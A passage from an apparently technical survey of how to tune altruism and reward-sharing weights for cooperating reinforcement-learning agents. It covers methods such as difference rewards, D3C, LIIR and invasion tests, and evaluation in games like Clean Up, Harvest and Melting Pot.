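When the goal was the total, some agents cleaned all the time and ended the episode with a loss. When the goal was the worst-off agent, the coding agent added a way to share the work in all four runs. In three runs the agents took turns cleaning, and in the other they all switched between cleaning and eating together. The coding agent's instructions did not mention taking turns. Aiming for fairness barely lowered the total with Gemini but lowered it by about 18 per cent with Claude Sonnet.

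In Gathering, a game where agents compete for apples but nobody has to clean, maximising the total return was enough to make the agents' returns almost equal. A designer may therefore need a separate fairness goal mainly in games where some of the work brings no reward to the agent that does it.

Gallego points out that one program ran all ten agents, so cooperation was not tested against each agent's self-interest. An agent that learned from its own points could skip its turn at the river and eat while the other nine kept to the schedule. A reward program for Clean Up would have to make such an agent prefer to take its turn.

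## Learning separate weights for each agent

A single program can assign cleaning turns to ten agents, but agents that learn separately have to find their own division of labour. Giving them all the same reward weights can make this harder, even when a single score measures the whole group's performance.

Suppose two agents share a shelter. At each step, each agent either looks for food or guards the shelter, and the pair scores 1 if they do different jobs and 0 if they do the same one. The agents choose independently, and each agent's weight on exploring determines how often it looks for food. If agent 1 does so with probability p₁ and agent 2 with probability p₂, their average score per step is

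W = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

If the agents share weights, p₁ and p₂ are equal and the score cannot exceed 0.5. Separate weights allow one agent to always look for food while the other always guards, which scores 1.

### Following the gradient

A grid search over separate weights is rarely practical, and evolutionary search also has to test many candidates. A gradient method starts from one set of weights and improves it in small steps:

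1. The agents act under their current weights.
2. For each weight, the program estimates how a small increase would change the agent's behaviour.
3. It estimates how that change in behaviour would affect the population's fitness.
4. It multiplies the two estimates, moves the weight a little in the direction that raises fitness, and returns to step 1.

If xₖ stands for agent k's behaviour and α for the size of the step, the rule is

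new θₖ = θₖ + α · (dW/dxₖ) · (dxₖ/dθₖ)

In the effort game, an agent's effort x rises by 0.5 for each unit of λ, and the pair's total fitness rises by 2 − 2x for each unit of effort. At λ = 0, the effort is 0.5, so total fitness rises by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for each unit of λ. With α = 1, the weight λ goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75 and 0.875, and approaches the population's best value of 1.

Usually there is no formula for the agents' behaviour, so the program estimates these rates from experience. When a higher weight on exploring would have made an agent's recent actions more likely, the program raises that weight if the team did better than usual after those actions and lowers it if the team did worse.

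In the shelter example, the score changes at the rate 1 − 2p₂ as agent 1 looks for food more often, and at the rate 1 − 2p₁ as agent 2 does. If p₁ starts at 0.51 and p₂ at 0.49, the rates are 0.02 and −0.02. Agent 1 therefore looks for food a little more often and agent 2 a little less, and the gap grows with every step until each agent has one job. If the program averages the two rates and applies the result to both agents, the rates cancel out and neither agent specialises.

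### Two planners with one score

In *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) tested separate weights with pairs of agents that received the same team reward at every step. Each agent simulated possible futures to a fixed depth, then took the action that looked best under its own reward. The agents knew exactly how the world worked but could not communicate, so each predicted its partner's next action from how often the partner had taken each action.

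Each agent's reward was the team reward plus its own weight θ times a feature. This feature was like the one in the search for worms, except that it depended on how long ago the agent had last visited a square, regardless of what it had done there. A positive θ encouraged an agent to explore, and a negative θ encouraged it to stay where it was. Both weights started at 0.

The researchers built two games. In Food-Shelter, food appeared at the end of one of five corridors, and when an agent gathered it, new food appeared in a different corridor. The shelter broke with probability 0.3 at each step and stayed broken until an agent went there to repair it. The team gained 1 point for each meal and lost points while the shelter was broken. In Pursuit, two agents had to pin a fleeing prey in a corner, and the team gained 1 point for each capture. A lifetime was 5,000 steps in Food-Shelter and 10,000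 in Pursuit, and the researchers averaged their results over 100 runs.

| What each agent planned with | Food-Shelter | Pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward only | Far behind | Far behind |
| Team reward plus one learned weight for both agents | Close second | Best |
| Team reward plus a separate learned weight for each | Best | Second |

The program learned a common weight for both agents by averaging their gradients. In Food-Shelter, separate weights usually took opposite signs. One agent learned a slightly positive weight and searched the corridors, while the other learned a slightly negative weight and stayed near the shelter. In Pursuit, both agents needed to explore, so their separate weights were roughly equal. Liu and colleagues suggested that the common weight did better there because learning one number was easier than learning two.

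Learning the weights takes computing time that the agents could have used for planning. Sequeira and colleagues did not account for this, but Liu and colleagues did by comparing the versions at equal computing time per decision. Learning a weight was still a better use of that time than more planning.

To measure specialisation, the researchers divided each agent's meals gathered by its total meals and repairs, then took the difference between the two agents' scores. An agent with 90 meals and 10 repairs scores 0.9, and a partner with 10 meals and 90 repairs scores 0.1, so their specialisation is 0.8. Agents with learned weights generally specialised more than agents with only the team reward, but this difference disappeared as planning deepened. At the greatest depth, agents with only the team reward specialised as much or more.

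Another test added a fifth movement, staying in place, which is useful at the shelter but wastes time for an agent looking for food. It also gives the planner more possibilities to search. In one setting, the food-gathering agent stayed in place 1,113 times with only the team reward and 185 times with learned weights. The extra action also made the two learned weights differ more.

The results depended on how the agents predicted each other. In Food-Shelter, predictions worked best when they used only the partner's location. When an agent's predictions also used its own location and the food's, the team did worse, and both agents' weights were negative on average, so neither had a reward for exploring. Learned weights still beat the plain team reward with all seven prediction methods tested.

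Both agents always received the same team reward, so they had no conflict of interest, and the exploration feature did not depend on how the partner fared. Separate weights helped by compensating for limited planning and by dividing the work. A team's improvement with separate weights therefore does not show that the weights have reconciled the agents' interests. The gain was also modest, even in Food-Shelter, which the researchers designed to need two roles.

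### Credit assignment and difference rewards

An agent learns little about its own actions from a team reward, as with any group reward. It can even earn a high reward while doing very little, which *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) calls the lazy agent problem. Working out how much each agent contributed is called credit assignment.

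A difference reward is one solution. It pays agent k the team's score minus the score the team would have had without agent k:

Dₖ = W(all agents) − W(all agents except k)

Suppose three robots score 1 for each landmark that at least one of them covers. Robots 1 and 2 are at landmark X, and robot 3 is at landmark Y.

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Team score | D₁ | D₂ | D₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
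| X | X | Y | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Z | X | Y | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | X | None | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, removing robot 1 would not lower the team's score, because robot 2 is at the same landmark. If robot 1 moves to the empty landmark Z, its difference reward rises from 0 to 1, and the team's score also rises by 1. In the last row, robot 3 leaves its landmark at the same time, so the team's score stays at 2. If robot 1 learned from the team's score, its move would earn no extra reward, but its difference reward still rises by 1.

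The subtracted score doesn't depend on what agent k does, so an action that raises the agent's difference reward raises the team's score by the same amount. In the effort game, an agent with this reward learns an effort of 1, as it does with λ = 1, but with no search for weights. Difference rewards don't remove every coordination problem, however. In the first row, robots 1 and 2 both have a reason to go to Z, and if both go, they leave X empty and still overlap.

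Difference rewards come from research on "collective intelligence" by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who looked for individual rewards that would lead agents to raise a common score. Liu and colleagues noted that this approach doesn't account for the agents' limitations, such as shallow planning. It also requires working out what would have happened without an agent. In a simulation, the designer can run the step again without that agent. Another method, COMA, trains a network to estimate the value of the agents' joint actions, then compares the action an agent took with the alternatives while holding the other agents' actions fixed.

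### Learning a reward for each teammate

A designer can also have the program learn the extra reward. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) did this for single agents. The method added a learned bonus to the game's reward and adjusted the bonus by following the gradient of the game's score. It improved learning in all 15 Atari games tested and in four of five simulated robot tasks with delayed rewards.

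Du, Han and colleagues (2019), in *LIIR*, extended the method to teams. Each agent learns from

team reward + λ × its own learned reward

Here λ is a fixed number that controls the size of the learned part of the reward. A network calculates the learned reward at each step, so this reward can change with the situation, unlike a fixed weight on a feature. The inner loop updates each agent's policy to increase the combined reward. The outer loop then calculates how a small change in the learned reward would have altered the policy update, and how the altered policy would have changed the team's return. It adjusts the learned reward in the direction that raises the team's return, which is the only measure of success.

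Teams trained this way did better in battles from the video game StarCraft II than teams trained with several existing methods, including COMA. But the improvement is not in itself evidence that the agents specialised, because agents with different rewards can still play the same role. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference where the paper appeared, also pointed out that many of the agents' learned rewards overlapped (NeurIPS, 2019). Agents that see similar things may simply get similar rewards.

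Later, *AIIR-MIX* (2023) replaced the sum of the team's and the agent's rewards with a network that can combine them differently as the environment changes.

Xia and Herrmann returned to ordinary weights. Their team of agents has several objectives, and the designer fixes each one's weight in the team's score. Each agent also learns its own weights for the same objectives. For example, a designer might value speed and safety equally, while one agent learns mainly from speed and another mainly from safety. The program uses COMA's method to estimate each agent's contribution to each objective separately, and adjusts the individual weights according to how the resulting policy updates affect the team's score.

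Only one of the two versions adjusts the individual weights to the current situation. In tests with simulated particles, both versions found better combinations of the objectives than existing methods, and the one that adjusts to the situation did best. The agents shared a common goal, so these results, like those from StarCraft, do not show how to handle a conflict of interest.

### Mixing rewards when interests conflict

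In games such as Clean Up, agents have their own returns, and a method for choosing separate weights has to deal with the conflict directly. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *D3C*, had agents learn how much of each other's rewards to take into account. They worked with losses, which are negative rewards, and measured conflict by the price of anarchy:

ρ = (total loss at the worst equilibrium) / (lowest possible total loss)

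If ρ is 1, even the worst equilibrium is as good for the group as perfect coordination. D3C looks for new losses f′ that keep the agents' total loss the same and minimise

ρ(f′) + ν × (distance between f′ and the original losses)

The second term, with weight ν, discourages larger changes than necessary.

Each agent divides its loss between itself and the other agents, using shares that add up to 1. Passing on some of its loss gives another agent an incentive to reduce it. Suppose agent 1 keeps 90 per cent of its loss and passes 10 per cent to agent 2, while agent 2 keeps 70 per cent and passes 30 per cent to agent 1. If their original losses are 4 and 1, agent 1 learns from 0.9 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.9 and agent 2 from 0.1 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.1. The total is still 5. Agent 1 now weights agent 2's loss 0.3/0.9 as much as its own, so λ = 1/3. Agent 2 chose the 30 per cent, so it has in effect set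 agent 1's altruism.

Calculating ρ exactly would require finding both the worst equilibrium and the best possible outcome. Gemp and colleagues instead derived an upper bound that each agent can estimate as it learns. In practice, agent i adjusts its shares to reduce

max(0, rate at which its mixed loss is rising + ε)

where ε is a small constant. An agent whose loss is falling mostly leaves its shares alone, and one whose loss is rising changes them. In the version for reinforcement learning, an agent tries a small random change to its shares for a few rounds of training and moves the other way if its loss increases. Every agent starts by keeping 99 per cent of its own loss.

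### From traffic jams to Clean Up

In one test, four drivers each chose a route. Without a shortcut, they split evenly between two routes and each took 65 minutes. After the researchers added a shortcut, selfish drivers all used it, and each took 80 minutes. These times fit a network with two roads that take 10 minutes per driver using them, two that always take 45, and a shortcut that takes no time. When all four drivers use the shortcut, they spend 40 minutes on each of the two crowded roads, and a driver who switched to another route would take 85. Drivers using D3C brought the average time close to the 65-minute optimum.

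An extra action therefore harmed selfish drivers even though they chose well, whereas the option to stay in place harmed Liu and colleagues' agents because it made planning harder. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the same point about experiments in which agents do worse with more actions. The worse result may be the correct equilibrium of a different game. In that case, better learning would not fix it, and the designer would have to change the rewards or have one planner decide for everyone.

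In Clean Up, D3C raised both the group's total return and the agents' individual returns compared with selfish learning. When agents learned from the group's total instead, three always ate and two always cleaned. With D3C, the agents took turns and all earned some reward.

One reason may be that D3C stops adjusting when the agents' mixed losses stop rising, even if the total loss could still fall. Gemp and colleagues showed this in a game where agent 1's loss is x₁² and agent 2's is x₂² − 1.1x₁². The total loss can fall without limit, but only if agent 1's loss grows without limit. D3C stopped with a loss of about 1.08 for agent 1 and −1.16 for agent 2.

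Separate shares also allow agents to form teams. In a simulated election with two parties of two candidates each, candidates hurt their own party by attacking each other. After training, each candidate split about 92 per cent of its loss almost equally between itself and its party colleague, and gave about 4 per cent to each opponent. A single weight on everyone else's outcome could not have produced this split. Gemp and colleagues mention earlier research by McKee and others in which populations with mixed social value orientations achieved higher fitness than uniform ones.

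Agents in D3C cannot refuse to take on another agent's losses. Gemp and colleagues acknowledged that a real market would need a stage where agents could accept or decline an exchange. They also tried the opposite arrangement, in which agents chose how much of others' losses to take on, but it made little progress in their Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Paying agents and shaping their learning

Recent methods differ in who sets the extra rewards and what they cost. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a leader that pays independent agents for particular actions in particular situations. Each agent learns from its original reward plus the payment, and the leader adjusts the payments by gradient steps to maximise

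the leader's own return − w × (cost of the payments)

D3C only moves reward between agents, so it needs no extra reward from outside the group. A leader does add reward from outside, which may be easier to arrange when the agents have different owners who would not accept each other's losses.

*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) trains a model to predict rewards that lead agents towards a chosen social measure. The designer can change the measure without changing the learning algorithm. When the measure was the group's efficiency multiplied by its equality, the agents at first overused their shared resource even more than when the measure was efficiency alone. They ended with high equality, so judging the measure early in training would have been misleading. The reward model received data from only one agent at a time, yet it learned to reward an outcome that depends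 on the whole group.

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, used a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes the policy update directly. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation. The method adds the other agents' advantages to an agent's own, each multiplied by

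βγ × (fading total of the agent's own past advantages)

where β is a constant and γ is the discount factor. Each agent therefore has a separate weight on the others that changes at every step. The weight is positive if its recent actions have turned out well for it and negative if they have turned out badly.

They tested this in an economic simulation with five companies and three investors. Companies could spend money to reduce the risk of climate disasters, which affected all of them. With the original settings, even a huge bonus for investing in greener companies made almost no difference, because the price of anarchy was close to 1 and there was no real dilemma to solve. After the researchers made spending on climate risk 70 times as effective, bonuses raised the group's total wealth. Advantage Alignment raised it further and required much less spending than the bonuses. It is therefore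 worth checking whether the individual and group aims differ before building a method to reconcile them.

### Moving targets, local optima and larger groups

When all the weights change at once, each agent may adjust to behaviour that its partners are about to change. In the shelter example, suppose both agents look for food 40 per cent of the time. Each would raise the score by looking more often, at a rate of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If only agent 1 takes a step of 0.2, it moves to 60 per cent and the score rises from 0.48 to 0.52. If both agents take that step, the score stays at 0.48. On the next step, both return to 40 per cent, and this can go on indefinitely. Taking smaller steps or updating the agents in turn prevents these swings.

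Liu and colleagues' agents settled into stable roles in most runs, even though each agent's partner was also changing its weight. D3C was less steady in a coin-collecting game, where agents learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins for a while, and then cooperated again. Gemp and colleagues saw this pattern with many settings.

A gradient method can also stop at a poor solution, as with the robots that both preferred the worse door. Gemp and colleagues gave an example with two agents that already share their losses equally. One combination of actions gives the best total loss, −1, and another gives −0.75, but any small change from the second increases the loss. Starting from random policies, the agents end up at the second combination three times out of seven. A designer can reduce this risk by repeating the search from several starting points, but this multiplies the computation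 needed.

Learning separate weights also takes more computation as the number of agents grows. In Liu and colleagues' method, each agent learns its own weights in parallel, so the computation per agent stays the same as the team grows. However, this doesn't make it any easier to tell from the team's score how good one agent's weights are. D3C has a share for every pair of agents, including each agent with itself, so five agents have 25 shares and a hundred have 10,000. Exact gradients would also require each agent to calculate how its shares affect every other agent's learning. Random trials avoid that calculation, but each trial gives an agent only one noisy number for adjusting all its shares.

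A method that works for a pair can fail in a slightly larger group. When Gemp and colleagues had each agent adjust its shares to reduce its original loss instead of its mixed loss, the method worked in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma but failed with three, five and ten players. Sometimes the conflict itself appears only in larger groups. Willis and colleagues added selfish agents to Harvest one at a time. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing in every run, but groups of five to seven ate them all, so weights tuned for four agents may not work for seven.

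## Checking that the tuned weights hold up

Tuned weights can stop working when agents are added, when the owner of one agent switches it to different weights, when the agents meet partners they never trained with, or when the payoffs change. A high score at the end of the search does not rule out any of these problems, so a designer has to test for them separately.

### Comparing the two kinds of tuning

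The designer first trains the agents in three separate runs, with weights tuned for the population, with individually tuned weights, and on their own fitness alone. All three runs need the same learning algorithm and training time, and fresh random seeds. The designer then reports every agent's fitness as well as the total, since the total can be high even when one agent gets nothing.

A comparison that leaves out individually tuned weights would exaggerate the benefit of tuning for the population. In the effort game where the two efforts reinforce each other (k = 0.5), weights tuned for the pair give each agent 0.89 more than fitness-only rewards do, but individual tuning alone provides 0.39 of that 0.89.

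### The invasion test

The second step is to find out whether one agent would do better with a different reward:

1. Record every agent's fitness in the tuned population.
2. Replace one agent with an untrained learner whose reward is its own fitness.
3. Let all the agents learn until their behaviour settles. The original agents keep their tuned weights but can change their policies.
4. Record every agent's fitness again.
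5. Repeat with other random seeds, and with the newcomer in each agent's place.

In the original effort game, the results are:

| Agents | Agent 1's fitness | Agent 2's fitness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tuned for the pair (λ = 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 1 replaced by a fitness-only learner | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Both fitness-only (λ = 0) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The newcomer gets 1.25, while the agent it replaced got 1, so an owner who cares only about agent 1 has a reason to switch. The newcomer also does better than its partner, which drops to 0.5. But if agent 2's owner switches too, both agents get 0.75. The designer can also reverse the test by putting one agent with λ = 1 next to a fitness-only partner. That agent gets 0.5 instead of 0.75, so neither agent in a fitness-only pair has an incentive to return to the tuned weights alone.

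A newcomer can do better than its partner but worse than the agent it replaced. In the game with k = 0.5, two individually tuned agents (λ = 1/3) get 1.50 each. If a fitness-only newcomer replaces one of them, it gets 1.44 and its partner drops to 1.14. The newcomer is ahead of its partner, but its owner has lost by switching. A program that copies the better agent of each pair will still spread the selfish weight. In a large population with random pairs, however, most of the original agents never meet the newcomer and still get 1.50, so selection across the whole population would remove it.

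The test also needs a control, because the agents may divide the work differently after retraining. In Clean Up, this alone could let a newcomer collect several hundred apples when the full-time cleaner it replaced collected none. The designer should therefore repeat the replacement with an untrained agent that has the tuned weights. Only the difference between the two newcomers' results measures the effect of the weights.

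A newcomer with other weights can be more dangerous than a fitness-only learner. In Hawk–Dove, a selfish pair trivially passes the test against a fitness-only learner, but a spiteful agent can exploit the pair. A more thorough test would search for the newcomer's best weights instead of setting them in advance.

Willis and colleagues ran a quicker version without relearning. They mixed trained cooperative and selfish policies in every proportion and averaged each mixture's results over 225 episodes. In Harvest, the group's total rose with every added cooperator, but an agent did better by being selfish however many others cooperated. In Clean Up, the total jumped when the number of cooperators went from one to two, because at least two agents must clean at once to reduce the pollution. Each kind of policy came from a single training run. The policies were also fixed, so the cooperators could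 not learn to respond to the selfish agents.

The same test showed that a third game, Externality Mushrooms, was not a social dilemma by the researchers' definition. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 points divided among all five agents, and eating either colour makes more of that colour grow. Agents trained from scratch ate almost only red mushrooms and scored poorly. But the selfish choice was generally to eat green ones, because the other agents would then eat the new green mushrooms and the first agent would get a share of those points. Agents learned this when the researchers started with one agent and gradually added the others. The agents trained from scratch had scored poorly because they learned poorly, so rewarding them for the others' success would not have addressed the cause.

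### The self-interest level

The invasion test shows whether an agent gains by switching. To measure how much concern for others would make cooperation worthwhile, Willis and colleagues used the self-interest level, s*. This is the largest share s of its own reward that each agent can keep under reward exchange and still do best by cooperating, whatever the others do, so a high s* means that a little sharing is enough.

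In their Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gets 1 for defecting and gives its partner 3 by cooperating. The last two columns of the table show the agent's reward after the exchange.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Agent keeps 75% | Agent keeps 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1.2 |
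| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the agent keeps a share s of its own reward, defecting earns it s × 1 and cooperating earns it (1 − s) × 3 through its partner. These are equal at s* = 3/4, or an altruism weight of λ = 1/3. If the agent keeps any less, cooperating is better whatever its partner does.

The self-interest level cannot fall below 1/n, because cooperating always benefits an agent under the common reward that agents get at that share. The level is also hard to compare between groups of different sizes. If a cooperator's gift of 3 is divided equally among all the other agents, s* is 0.75 for two agents, 0.43 for five and 0.25 for ten, while λ stays at 1/3. Agents in a larger group don't need to put more weight on each other's rewards, but each one has to divide the reward it gives away among more recipients.

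A threshold also gives little information about games where effort varies smoothly. In the effort game, only s = 1/2 produces the highest total, so s* has its lowest possible value for two agents. But if each agent keeps two thirds of its reward, the pair already gets three quarters of the possible gain.

### Unequal transfers

Agents may be able to keep more if they share only with those whose behaviour affects them. Let tᵢⱼ be the share of agent i's reward that goes to agent j. Willis and colleagues found the best shares with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. The program maximises z under these conditions:

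- every agent keeps at least z of its own reward;
- each share is between 0 and 1, and each agent's shares add up to 1;
- for each agent, and for every combination of the others' actions, cooperating pays at least as much after the transfers as defecting.

Suppose three agents stand in a ring, and each one's cooperation gives 3 to the next agent and nothing to the third. With equal sharing, the agents can keep only 60 per cent of their own rewards, because each gives part of its reward to an agent whose choice doesn't affect it. The linear program has each agent give 25 per cent to the one that helps it, so all three keep 75 per cent. With ten agents, they would still keep 75 per cent, compared with 25 per cent under equal sharing. In an irregular three-player game that Willis and colleagues made up, unequal transfers raised the share each agent could keep from 0.364 to 0.487.

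Unequal transfers can also assign roles. In another game, the total reward is highest when exactly two of the three agents cooperate. Equal sharing treats all three alike, so it cannot determine which one should defect. The linear program can assign the roles once somebody has chosen the defector, but the agents can then keep only 3/11 of their rewards.

The method needs a complete table of payoffs, and the number of conditions for n agents grows as n × 2ⁿ⁻¹. On a laptop, the program took 0.02 seconds for eight agents and 86 seconds for 17, and each extra agent roughly tripled the time. At that rate, 25 agents would take more than six days.

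### Values measured in learned games

Clean Up and Harvest have no such table, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level with the search described earlier, which gradually lowers the share that selfish agents keep.

| Game | Agents | Estimated self-interest level | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | Not a dilemma | – |

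The lowest possible value for seven agents is 0.14, so both games needed a good deal of sharing but much less than a common reward. The difference between their estimates is uncertain because it depends on the significance threshold. Willis and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1, which rejected the level 0.29 in Clean Up, where the p-value was 0.06. At the more usual threshold of 0.05, that level would have passed, and the two games would have had the same estimate.

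Another test used agents that had never shared a world with others and so had no selfish habits to overcome. These agents cooperated at the estimated level of reward sharing, and did better there than with a common reward. They also learned to cooperate when they kept slightly more of their own reward, but it took longer. The estimated level is therefore safe for a group that may already be behaving selfishly, and a new group may need less sharing.

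A self-interest level protects a population from invasion only if the agents actually transfer their rewards. In a recording of the trained Clean Up agents, one agent cleaned all the time and picked no apples. It kept cleaning because its learning reward included a share of the others' apples. Its individual fitness is 0 unless the others actually give it some of their apples. If the share exists only in the training program, the cleaner's owner would gain by switching it to fitness-only learning.

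Even then, somebody has to enforce the agreement, and an agent may have no reason to join it. In Chicken, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate anyway can get 4 by defecting, but only 3 by joining an agreement under which both cooperate.

### Unfamiliar partners

The invasion test lets the agents relearn, but robots or programs in use may have to deal immediately with agents they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) provides a set of tests for this. The agents train in one world, then stop learning and meet unfamiliar agents there. The trained agents are the majority in a resident test and the minority in a visitor test. The main score is the mean return of the trained agents alone.

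Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, described nine such tests for Clean Up with seven players. Four of them show why no fixed amount of cleaning is right for every group:

| Test | Trained agents | Strangers | What the strangers do | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | 3 | 4 | Clean a lot and rarely eat | Eat, and leave the cleaning to them |
| Resident | 4 | 3 | Eat and never clean | Clean together, then get back to the apples quickly |
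| Visitor | 3 | 4 | Clean for 200 steps, then eat for 200 | Clean while they eat |
| Resident | 6 | 1 | Cleans only if at least two others do | Have at least two agents clean |

Leibo and colleagues compared agents trained on their own returns with agents trained on the group's mean return. Overall, the selfish agents did better in tests with unfamiliar agents. In Stag Hunt, some agents trained on the mean did as well as selfish ones during training but scored closer to random behaviour in the tests. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. Clean Up was an exception, because only agents trained on the mean learned to do much better than random.

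The Stag Hunt result did not hold in the 2022 version, which had more tests and an improved learning algorithm. In that version, agents trained on the mean did best in Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and open Harvest, though selfish agents still did better overall. A poor score with strangers can therefore come from the training method as much as from the weights. A designer can tell these causes apart by letting the agents resume learning among the strangers. If their scores recover with the same weights, the agents had probably just never met such partners, and training with more varied partners may be enough.

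Leibo and colleagues also filled every place in a game with copies of one agent. This shows which agents depend on a division of labour. In Clean Up, seven copies of an agent that only eats will get nothing, even if the original did well alongside agents that cleaned.

A good score with strangers doesn't prove that agents cooperate. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed a Melting Pot contest with agents from 23 teams. The top entries were more likely than others to score well in tests that didn't require cooperative abilities, and the winner used hand-written rules for particular games. Some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities. The researchers inferred these abilities using a statistical model that depends on how people labelled each test's demands.

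It therefore helps to measure the strangers' rewards too. In Leibo and colleagues' visitor tests, strangers usually earned more beside agents trained on the mean than beside selfish ones. The trained agents' own score does not include this benefit.

The same tests can be run on agents built from language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, reported on a 2024 contest that used resident and visitor tests in situations such as haggling and labour disputes. They described a resident test with uncooperative strangers as a test of robustness to invasion. The agents negotiated with moderate success but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms.

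### Changed payoffs

Weights can also fail when the rewards in the game change, for example because a sensor wears out or apples become more valuable. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that reward and penalise each other. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3.

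One existing method, MATE, has agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. In this game, a token must be worth at least 1 to make cooperation the better choice. If all the payoffs become ten times larger, the dilemma is the same, but a token must be worth at least 10.

A weight λ on the partner's payoff doesn't have this problem. Cooperating here lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so the agent cooperates if λ is above 1/2, whatever the scale of the payoffs. But features with fixed sizes, such as the +1 for approval in the 2011 foraging game, would become a tenth as important relative to food if food rewards were ten times larger.

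Altmann and colleagues proposed DRIVE, which uses differences in reward instead of fixed tokens. When an agent does at least as well as it expected, it sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the sender's reward. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward, and a neighbour that received several messages subtracts the lowest difference it calculated from its own reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this in effect swaps the rewards of a lone defector and its victim. The defector learns from −3 and the cooperator from 0, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does.

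They trained agents for 4,000 rounds of learning under four schedules:

- payoffs grew steadily to five times their original size;
- payoffs shrank to about 2 per cent of their original size;
- payoffs started at ten times their original size and rose in steps;
- payoffs swung up and down, falling almost to zero three times.

The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a coin-collecting game with two or four agents, and Harvest with 12 agents. With constant payoffs, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well. DRIVE's cooperation hardly changed under the first three schedules. Under the fourth, it dipped when the payoffs nearly vanished, then recovered. MATE got much worse in every case except Harvest with steadily growing payoffs, and sometimes did worse than plain selfish learners.

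Inequity-averse agents also did badly, but the changes in payoff don't explain this. Altmann and colleagues gave them a weight of only 0.05 on the penalty for being ahead. A lone defector is 3 points ahead, so its reward falls from 0 to −0.15, still much better than the −1 it would get by cooperating. The weight would have to be above 1/3 to make defecting alone worse than cooperating, however the payoffs are scaled.

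In all four schedules, every agent's payoffs changed by the same factor at the same time. Changing the ratio of benefit to cost is a harder test. If cooperating gives the partner 1.5 instead of 2, λ must be above 2/3 to sustain cooperation, so agents tuned to λ = 0.6 will stop cooperating. A designer can lower the benefit in small steps until cooperation fails to measure the weights' safety margin.

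DRIVE also depends on honest messages. An agent that sends false replies can cause others to be penalised unfairly. If no agent follows the procedure, the group reverts to ordinary selfish learning.

### Reading weights back from behaviour

A designer may want to know the weights of somebody else's agents, or check that an owner hasn't changed them. Inferring rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and social weights make it harder.

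Suppose an agent in the effort game works at 0.75. It may have λ = 0.5 and the usual cost of x², or it may be selfish and find work easier, with a cost of only ⅔x². Observing the agent longer with the same partner won't distinguish these cases, because the effort is the same in both. Pairing it with a new partner that benefits twice as much from its work would, because an altruist would raise its effort to 1 while a selfish agent would stay at 0.75.

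Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, proved a general version of this. In their model, agent i's reward is

rᵢ + λᵢ × (the average of the other agents' own rewards)

where rᵢ depends on the situation and on what agent i does. Observing a single group leaves several combinations of rᵢ and λᵢ that explain the behaviour equally well. If the observer sees each agent in two different groups, and the partners behave differently enough to change the consequences of the agent's actions, only one value of λᵢ fits. The agent's own reward is then known too, apart from an added constant. One extra agent can be enough. With three agents and a two-player game, there are three possible pairs, and each agent appears in two of them.

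The proof assumes that the agents have finished learning, know each other's rewards and care equally about everyone. It would not apply directly to the election candidates trained with D3C, because they shared much more with their own party than with their opponents.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their methods on random three-player games with four agents, using the same total amount of data whether it came from one group or four. Random guessing would give an error of 1. The best method's error in estimating altruism rose from 0.024 with four groups to 0.352 with one. A second method's error rose only from 0.040 to 0.059, so a single group can still be informative if the assumptions about behaviour are right.

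The researchers also simulated a kitchen in which three slightly antisocial chefs worked in pairs. The best method estimated the chefs' altruism with an error of 0.008 using data from all three pairs, compared with 0.076 using data from one. They then replaced one chef with an agent that used the estimated rewards and a chosen level of altruism. When the estimates came from all three pairs, raising that level helped the partner about as much as it should have. When they came from an existing method that used data from only one pair, raising the level did not help the partner and sometimes harmed it, because the agent acted on a wrong estimate of the partner's rewards.

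The kitchen had 3,420 possible states, and the methods required an exact model of how it worked. They can't yet handle games like Clean Up, where agents see only part of a large map.

### Recognising failures and choosing a remedy

The tests above produce different patterns when something is wrong:

| Pattern in the data | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
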